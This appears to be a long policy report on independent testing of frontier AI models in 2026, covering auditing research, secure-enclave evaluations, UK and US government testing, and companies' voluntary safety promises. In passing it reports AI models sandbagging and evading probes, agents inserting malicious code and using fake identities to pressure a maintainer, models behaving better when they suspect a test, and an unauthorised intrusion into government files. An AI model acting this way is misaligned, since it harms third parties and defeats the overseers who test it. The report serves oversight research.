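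| METR, Anthropic's research speed, August–October 2026 | Internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact, and METR could say so |
| METR, inside Anthropic since October 2026 | Internal systems, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Narrow redactions that METR can publicly dispute |
| SecureBio, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | Review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve publication |

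METR's terms with developers improved during 2026. In June OpenAI could legally have blocked some of METR's conclusions, though METR says it changed none. Anthropic has now given up any veto over METR's findings. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations. But the companies still choose their evaluators. METR also cannot see the architecture of Anthropic's models, so its new access may be better suited to checking the company's safety practices than to doing its own interpretability research.

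### Open-weight models as stand-ins

Much of what outsiders know about auditing comes from models that anyone can download. The sandbagging game, *AuditBench* and the study of secret knowledge together used Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and models from the French company Mistral. Cywiński and colleagues chose models for which other researchers had already published sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. Choices like this are sensible, but they keep research on older models. The main results in *AuditBench* come from Llama 3.3, which Meta released in 2024.

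Newer Chinese models are much closer to the frontier, only months behind by some estimates, so researchers can use them to study something more like the systems they worry about. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR carried out with no company involvement.

It is much less clear how far findings from these models apply to stronger closed ones. None of these auditing studies directly tested whether a tool developed on an open-weight model works as well on a closed frontier one. The closest evidence is discouraging, because the tools in *AuditBench* did not carry over well even between versions of the same Llama model. The plain-text tool succeeded in 86.6% of attempts on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing it. On models that had learned from example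 conversations and had the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Good results on Llama are therefore weak grounds for confidence about Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra.

Planted secrets may also be unrealistically easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of it, whereas a bad tendency that emerged over the whole of training might be more spread out. The sandbagging game may instead have been unrealistically hard, because a red team designed its models to fool auditors. A model that sandbagged without being designed to might reveal this in its written reasoning. Taylor and colleagues think such models could be easier or harder to catch.

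The general techniques seem to carry over from open models to closed ones. OpenAI has added classifiers to two GPT-5.6 models. They monitor the models' internal activity on sensitive subjects and can stop an unsafe answer while it is being produced. These classifiers are closely related to the probes that outside researchers use on open models. But a probe fitted to Llama won't work on GPT-5.6 without being refitted, because the two models represent concepts differently. Fitting a probe to a closed model requires access to that model's internal activity, which only the developer has or can grant.

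Open-weight models are good for developing methods and learning how often those methods fail, but finding no problem in Kimi does not show that Claude is free of it. Even with all of a Chinese model's weights, an outsider might still not know whether its developer had trained it to hide its reasoning.

### Testing without revealing secrets

Developers say they limit access partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, since a developer that sees them could train its next model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that good testing has to protect both sides' secrets, and that existing methods protect evaluators especially poorly.

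One solution is a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The developer and the evaluator first agree on the code that will run there. The hardware then produces a signed proof of which software it has loaded, so both sides can check that nobody has swapped the code. The developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test, releases only the results both sides have agreed to share, and shuts down.

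The non-profit OpenMined has built software for this, called PySyft. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe an early trial with Anthropic and AISI in 2024. It used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of real secrets. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. The computation took just over one minute, and people spent the rest of the time proposing, reviewing and approving the code.

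In August 2026, Google DeepMind ran a more realistic pilot on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, tested the model with unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's safety institute used its own questions. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

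CAISI is also interested, and in March 2026 it signed a research agreement with OpenMined to study how to evaluate AI when the model, the data or the test has to stay confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the work will inform voluntary standards and best practices. The agreement could make it easier for developers to agree to testing by CAISI, but CAISI's wider testing agreements are also voluntary, and this one gives it no new power over developers.

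So far these pilots have protected black-box tests. In principle, an enclave could also run interpretability tools on a closed model and return the findings without exposing the weights. Trask and colleagues note that researchers would first need a way to write code for a model without learning its secret design, and that a large model spread over many chips might leak information through the timing of signals between them. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once. Solving these problems would remove one of the better reasons for refusing access, but a developer could still refuse, and any test would still depend on the developer to approve the code and put the right model in the enclave.

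### Consent to study and willingness to use the results

Suppose outside researchers used open-weight models to perfect a probe for sandbagging, then published it. A leading developer that never gave outsiders access could still use the probe on its own models, so its secrecy would have hindered safety research fairly little. Whether the probe prevented any harm would depend on what the company did when it detected sandbagging. Delaying a release for a month because of a warning that outsiders can't see is much harder than giving a researcher access.

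What outsiders can learn from a model depends partly on how its developer trains it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on correct answers to remove possible sandbagging before relying on test results, but for a closed model only the developer can decide to do this. METR praised OpenAI for not training GPT-5.6 Sol against its visible reasoning, since doing so could teach a model to conceal its intentions. Outsiders who read the model's reasoning benefit from that decision but cannot require developers to make it.

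A developer can also misuse a good detector. Earlier research had shown that training can make a model evade probes, so the rules of the sandbagging game barred the red team from training a model to do so. A company under pressure to release a model might do it anyway, perhaps without meaning to deceive anyone, by treating the probe's warning as a fault and training the model until the warning disappeared. The probe would then classify the model as safe, and outsiders would need the training records or an employee's disclosure to discover what had happened.

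Researchers can develop interpretability methods with little consent from AI companies, but outsiders need almost complete consent to check a particular closed model. Amodei's plan to use a lead in AI for interpretability work avoids the need for outside access because the leader would study its own models, but it relies entirely on the leader acting on what it finds. Outsiders have more influence over a reluctant company when their evidence comes from a model's outputs. Any customer can repeat a test that makes a public model misbehave, and journalists and regulators can see the result. The company can withhold evidence of a worrying pattern inside a closed model.

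## Whether government testing survives a change of political will

Government testers are among the few outsiders who regularly examine a model before its release and with its safeguards off. AISI and CAISI have this access because developers agreed to give it and the US government has allowed it. In 2026 the US government changed its position on testing more than once, which provides some evidence of how much this access depends on political will.

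### How a government test works

The institute and the developer first sign an agreement. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, says CAISI's agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release, and allow testing in classified facilities.

The developer then supplies a version of the model, often with reduced safeguards, although an institute needs them switched on to test how well they work. Before launching Claude Fable 5 on June 9, Anthropic let the US government, AISI and private testers attack the model's safeguards. These testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours on the attacks, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The version may also be unfinished. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) is based partly on tests of a pre-release snapshot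 of Claude Opus 4.5. A developer can keep changing a model after handing over a snapshot, so the results may not fully apply to the finished product.

Testers usually get a few days with a model. President Trump's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly asked for 90 days. The order applies only to models with advanced hacking abilities, and it rules out any compulsory licence or approval for releasing a model.

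After a test, AISI tells the developer what it found, and the developer decides what to do. In the House of Lords on June 16, a peer said that AISI had found ways around Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, including some that might yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer wanted AISI to have the power to delay a launch. According to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister replied that AISI had tested the models and that the government had advised companies on the risks, but did not say whether the peer was right about the flaws.

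Anthropic says that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Both accounts could be true, because testers can find narrow gaps without finding a universal jailbreak. At present, the company decides whether those gaps are serious enough to delay a launch.

British ministers have shown little interest in giving AISI statutory powers. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether it would get them, the government answered that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). In April 2026, a minister described AISI's role as building evidence about the risks.

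### CAISI under two presidents

The Biden administration founded CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with it in 2024. The Trump administration kept the institute even though Trump disliked AI regulation. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it in June 2025 and presented the change as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". Tom's Hardware found that the institute's main work, testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, stayed largely the same. The new mission put more weight on helping industry and on tracking how American AI compares with foreign AI.

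The number of companies with CAISI agreements grew from two to five under an administration that was expected to care less about safety. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements to fit the administration's AI Action Plan, and on May 5, 2026, CAISI announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

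CAISI was less stable than its list of partners suggests. In April the administration picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run it. Burns moved across the country and gave up shares in Anthropic to take the job, but was out after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration over military use of its models. Mitchell (2026), in *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*, gives a milder account, in which the Commerce Department chose someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, got the job instead and resigned in July after about three months. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

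The administration also moved decisions elsewhere. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Some officials thought this gave a new group work CAISI was already doing, according to the Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. According to the same report, which relied on unnamed sources, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally.

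In early August, a White House official said the voluntary framework for these hacking tests was complete, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). More than a month later, the White House had still not published it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking test would help attackers and developers who wanted to train for it. But Liu (2026), in *Strengthening EO 14409's Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment*, points out that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres check the standard. They do not depend on developers for money, and they already have secure facilities, so they could do this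 without making the test public.

CAISI has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after the president told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that officials could alter or soften findings to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

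In October CAISI published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents break their operators' rules, which it wrote with the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. It also helped the company Scale AI develop a test of how models handle chemistry questions that could serve good or bad ends. But CAISI has stopped publishing its findings about particular companies' models, which customers, legislators and foreign governments could have used to check what the companies say about themselves.

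### What access has produced

AISI has had a steadier few years and has published more. For its first two years it shared results mainly inside government and with developers. In December 2025, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* brought together tests of more than 30 models. The report found that the best models completed under 9% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in 2023 and around half by 2025. A model had also completed a task meant for an expert with up to ten years' experience.

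The report's findings on safeguards depended more on cooperation. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes in one generation of models to several hours in the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* acknowledges that the testers still found some way around the safeguards of every system they tested. Anyone can try to jailbreak a public model, but few outsiders can do it for several companies over two years, with non-public details of the safeguards, and then discuss the fixes with the engineers.

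Access was most clearly useful in April 2026, when Anthropic announced the first Mythos model but did not release it publicly. AISI tested it and found it much better at cyberattacks than any model it had assessed before. AISI also estimated that frontier models' hacking abilities were doubling every four months, not every eight as it had previously thought. The UK government put both findings in an open letter to business leaders the week after Anthropic's announcement. Without access, ministers would have had to rely on Anthropic's own description of the model.

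AISI published its latest result on December 1. It had spent five months building a simulated company network, Zero Energy, without deliberately planting a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

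A well-run company would be harder to break into than the test network, which had no human defenders, one important Windows protection turned off, and a misconfigured router that gave the models a better start than AISI had intended. But AISI thinks the models are probably more capable than it measured, and *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) quotes it calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". An outsider with access only to the public product, with its safeguards on, could not have run the same test.

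Testing can also go wrong. On July 28, AISI gave several models a cybersecurity challenge with some safety filters off and internet access. In some runs, agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer to accept it. Cyber Daily's *Oh no, not again* (2026) reports that AISI found misconduct in 10 of 122 runs and began investigating within an hour of noticing it. AISI disclosed the incident a week later and changed its testing rules.

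In October the AI Security Institute published an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved this way. Researchers replayed the scenario and found that the model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real person with no part in the test. When asked separately about such an attack, the model often called it harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement might disappear outside a test.

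AISI could publish an embarrassing finding about two companies within days, which is a good argument for having testers who do not work for the developer. Governments also have reason to be careful with the access they have, because an institute that lets a dangerous model loose on the internet gives developers, and their host government, a reasonable excuse to share less.

### How Britain lost access and got it back

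On June 12, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. AISI had already finished its pre-release tests. But most of its testers in London are the kind of people the order was meant to exclude, and the US government had shown that it could cut off their access overnight.

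The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to find software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could find the same flaws, but it still trained a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that this filter blocked the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30.

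Approved American organisations had got Mythos 5 back four days earlier, while foreign partners had to wait. Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, which Reuters saw, said the department could reimpose them if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The episode therefore left US testers with more access than before, but Anthropic's promises were hardly voluntary, since it made them while its best product was switched off.

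On September 1 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving AISI access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The Financial Times, which broke the story, reported that Anthropic had given similar American organisations access.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the omission in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade. He wrote that Anthropic had kept the model inside the United States and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. In a passage quoted by Mint, he said AISI's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". With this careful wording, he promised coverage of the biggest advances but not of every company or every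 model.

Byrne also had difficulty getting information. On September 7 he had written to de Zoete to complain that AISI had still not confirmed a meeting his committee had requested almost two months earlier. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, called the request central to an inquiry the committee was trying to finish. Unlike Parliament, which can summon officials, AISI has no power to summon developers.

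On September 22 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to give new models to AISI until American agencies had tested them. An unnamed US official told Politico that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". Such a policy seems to conflict with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra in August, unless American agencies had already finished testing that model.

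A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story appeared in Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately respond. The request may explain why AISI never got Mythos 5.1, but nobody involved has said so publicly. Anthropic could also have decided on its own to withhold the model, perhaps to avoid another order like June's.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported that American developers could now share models with AISI before release without getting into trouble with Washington. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He was celebrating restored access, though ministers had never confirmed that AISI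 had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How firmly it is established |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | The US orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models | Anthropic announced it, and a US official confirmed the letter |
| June 30 | The US lifts the order | Anthropic announced it, and Reuters saw the letter |
| September 1 | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 without a test by AISI | AISI's director confirmed it, but the reason is unknown |
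| Late September | The White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from AISI | Politico reported it from unnamed sources, and an unnamed British official confirmed it |
| October 11 | The US drops the request | The Telegraph reported it |
| October 12 | AISI is testing the latest models | Narayan announced it, naming only Google's Gemini 4 Argon |

Narayan's example was a Google model, and Google was not one of the companies in the reported request. The Indian Express noted that the announcement did not name all the models AISI was testing. The December result is better evidence that OpenAI is cooperating again, because AISI had OpenAI's two newest flagship models with the safeguards off. However, both models were already public by the time AISI published. There is less evidence about Anthropic.

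The interruption lasted more than two weeks, which is short by government standards but longer than most pre-release tests. If the reports are right, AISI did not get to test the three models released on September 22 before the public had them. It could still test them afterwards, but by then customers were already exposed to any flaw it found.

### What other countries' institutes receive

AISI has also coordinated the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025. The network's ten members include the United States, the European Union, Canada, Australia, Singapore and Kenya, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Around the time AISI took over, the members met in San Diego and agreed to concentrate on the science of testing. In February 2026 the network published a summary of where its members agreed about evaluations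 and which questions were still open.

This work is useful because two institutes that test the same model in different ways may reach different conclusions. But the network only works on testing methods, so a member that wants to examine an unreleased model still has to persuade the developer on its own, and most members have little to offer in return. Singapore's institute took part in Google's trial of confidential testing in August, but the model was small and already on the market. When Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, every other member was in the same position as Britain, but without Britain's other agreements to fall back on.

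The European Union is the main exception because its AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model. Other members can work on open-weight models, as AISI does. In October, AISI tested whether removing dangerous material from the training data makes open-weight protein models safer. It did, but retraining such a model might undo the protection. An institute in Nairobi or Ottawa with enough computing power could do the same study without asking anyone for permission.

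In September, however, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. Australia would not have foreseen this through open-weight research, and its membership of the network gave it no right to examine the model in advance.

### Fragile access, durable interest

All this can be read as a success. Government testing outlived the administration that created it, and CAISI now has agreements with all five major American developers. Washington shut Britain out but reversed that decision within weeks. The developers dislike unpredictable reviews more than reviews themselves, and they did not use the confusion to escape testing. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both pressed the administration to write down a regular process for reviewing new models.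 OpenAI also called for a stronger CAISI.

Britain has also kept funding AISI, announcing another £120 million in late October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money pays for tests and also gives Britain some bargaining power. AISI already had the largest testing team of any government-backed body, and CAISI is small, so American officials would struggle to replace AISI's help quickly if they excluded it. Developers who excluded it would lose skilled people who find flaws before criminals do.

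But the October settlement, as ministers described it, gives Britain no rights. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together, and the Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, according to NDTV Profit. In both accounts, Britain regained access through personal diplomacy, which it would have to repeat with the next set of officials. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

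The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different things. Any American administration will want to know whether a new model can break into the Pentagon's computers, even if it doesn't care about AI safety. That probably explains why testing for the US government expanded in 2026 while so much else about CAISI was in disorder. But this interest gives an administration little reason to share the model with allies, publish the results or let an independent expert run the tests, and all three suffered.

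It may not protect every kind of test, either. The June order's classified benchmark measures hacking ability, and a model that deceives its users or quietly sabotages research might score no higher on it than an honest one. CAISI can still study such behaviour under its own agreements, but the White House's new process does not call for it. AISI does test for misaligned behaviour, so shutting it out would remove those tests as well as a second opinion on cybersecurity.

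British access also matters more now that CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on particular models. People outside government, including Americans, increasingly depend on the British government for official findings about American models. If the US government cut off British access again, American agencies might know as much as before, but Congress and the public would have only the companies' own reports and whatever private evaluators were allowed to publish.

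One year is limited evidence, and it covers only some of the ways that access can fail. The US government caused the clearest interruptions, while the leading companies were mostly willing to be tested. If one of those companies refused, AISI and CAISI could complain, but neither could make it hand over a model.

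## Whether voluntary commitments hold when they become costly

Nobody can make a developer keep most of its safety promises. A company that promises to describe what its new model can do gives up nothing if it would have done so anyway to advertise the model. Outsiders can learn whether a promise constrains a company only when keeping it would mean months of delay, a large expense or losing the lead to a competitor. Few such cases have arisen, and the clearest date from 2026.

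### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have internal and external testers attack their models to find dangers, to share information about risks with governments and each other, to protect unreleased weights from theft, and to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images. They said they intended to keep these commitments until laws on the same subjects came into force. President Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI but not the commitments.

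At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a potentially much more expensive promise. The signatories, eventually twenty, agreed to define in advance the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring its risk below that level. The promise has no exception for a company whose rivals go ahead, although each company sets its own threshold.

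They also agreed to publish safety frameworks. This was one of the easier commitments to keep, since it required only a document, yet eight of the twenty had not published one by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Three of the eight were Chinese.

### What the compliance studies found

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether 16 companies had kept the 2023 commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report flaws, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on about three-quarters of the answers and settled the rest with their co-authors.

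The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The companies did much better on some promises than others:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it (out of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
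| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Test for every kind of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

Broadly, companies kept the promises that cost little or helped their business. Protecting model weights is expensive, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on that commitment as a whole. But Wang and colleagues counted only what companies disclosed about themselves, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a broken promise. A company with good security may keep the details private to avoid helping thieves, and some of the 11 hardly train models at all. Other scores may be too high, because the researchers gave credit for a helpful step even when the company's other conduct contradicted it. They also couldn't tell whether companies would have behaved differently if they had promised nothing.

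A second study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored the promises in 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted every other company's best practices would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the criteria does not fully explain the low scores.

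Vagueness was a large part of the problem. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" a pause, or would act "as appropriate", without making clear who had the final say. None scored above 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their promises in later versions without a clear justification. The study graded documents, so a company could behave better or worse than its score. But outsiders will struggle to show that a company has broken a promise this vague.

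### OpenAI reaches its own threshold

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. This meant it had to apply one of its stricter promises to a valuable product.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model that reaches "High" needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. When OpenAI wrote the framework, it had not worked out which safeguards would be good enough for such a model, and it promised to "halt further development" until it had.

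According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Many other Astra projects had to wait until they met a tougher security standard. In November, OpenAI cited a training pause and a delayed model in *Managing frontier AI risk* as steps it had taken to meet its safety standards. These measures must have been expensive for a company in a close race.

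They also fell short of a halt, and OpenAI has since released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could answer that it never confirmed Critical abilities and had only failed to rule them out. The framework is unclear on whether that is enough to require a halt, so supporters can argue that OpenAI kept its promise, and critics that it did so only in part.

OpenAI also announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023. A company whose model has just reached a threshold knows more about where the threshold should be, but it also has more reason to move it. Under the existing version, OpenAI's leaders can already make decisions without waiting for the company's internal safety advisers and can accept any remaining risk, although the board can reverse their decisions. A critic had already complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework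 "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI never specified how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

Keeping a promise like this also requires staff whom executives listen to. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before its agents hacked Hugging Face (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

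### When a promise depends on what rivals do

OpenAI's framework also allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

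Other leading developers have written similar clauses. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and warned that its own use of them might depend on whether others adopted them. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed the company to lower its requirements if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, but Anthropic promised that it would then acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.

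The least careful developer could set the level of safeguards for everyone. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 100, and two careful developers, B and C, both have safeguards rated 80.

1. Developer A releases a model that is very good at hacking, with safeguards rated 20.
2. Criminals can now use A's model, so B's safeguards prevent fewer attacks than before. B decides that relaxing them would add little risk, announces the change and drops to 40.
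3. C sees that both its rivals are now below its own standard. It also drops to 40 so as not to lose customers for little benefit.
4. A no longer looks unusually careless, since the gap between it and the others has shrunk from 60 points to 20. It feels less pressure to improve. If it drops to 10, B and C can relax again.

B and C have kept their promises and are still more careful than A, but A has in effect set the level of caution for all three. The requirement to be more careful than the worst company doesn't prevent this, because that minimum falls whenever the worst company gets worse. An open-weight developer could have the same effect permanently, since it cannot recall its model.

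The reasoning in step 2 is sound for some kinds of misuse. A terrorist needs only one helpful model, so a second one may add little danger. The reasoning is much weaker for models that might act against their makers' intentions, because each company's model could go wrong separately. If each model independently has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, the risk from five models is almost 10%, so one company's recklessness doesn't justify others relaxing their precautions.

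One argument for these clauses is that a company that promised to keep its safeguards whatever happened might abandon the promise once a rival overtook it. OpenAI at least has to announce and explain the change, which would warn governments that standards were slipping. But OpenAI itself judges whether its conditions are met, and it may know little about a secretive rival's safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it.

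### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Since 2023 it had promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up, although by 2025 the clause about reckless rivals might have let it continue. Its new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the first group no longer includes a strict duty to pause. The company promised instead to report regularly and publicly on the risks of its models and to publish a list of safety goals.

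Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also argued that tests had proved too imprecise to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could meet the highest security standards without government help.

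These are serious reasons, but Anthropic could have foreseen the first in 2023. A promise to pause alone is useful mainly when rivals carry on. Critics therefore see the change as evidence that Anthropic kept the promise only while doing so was easy. The Center for AI Safety cited the change when it called the company unsafe in November. Chris Painter of METR also warned at the time that, without firm thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without ever raising alarm.

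Anthropic's old promise depended mainly on whether it could make its own next model safe. On November 30, Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which is a much harder condition to meet. The delay he announced the same day shows that Anthropic will still sometimes hold back, but no commitment required that delay, and Anthropic chose its length.

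The new policy is also in tension with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed. Under those commitments, Anthropic must still refuse to develop a model if it considers the risks intolerable and cannot reduce them, even if its rivals go ahead. But Anthropic decides which risks are intolerable, so it could continue training without admitting that it had broken the commitments.

The episode is also a reason to be careful with rankings. Anthropic's framework scored highest of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues graded, but the company dropped its most demanding promise about two months after they published. A framework shows what a company is willing to promise today, but may be weak evidence of what it will promise once its models are more dangerous.

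### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks each company that trains frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and prevent models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
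2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's Jeff Bezos, AMD's Lisa Su and two executives from the data company Palantir attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The missing signatures of Microsoft and Amazon matter most because both companies train frontier models and had signed the 2023 commitments.

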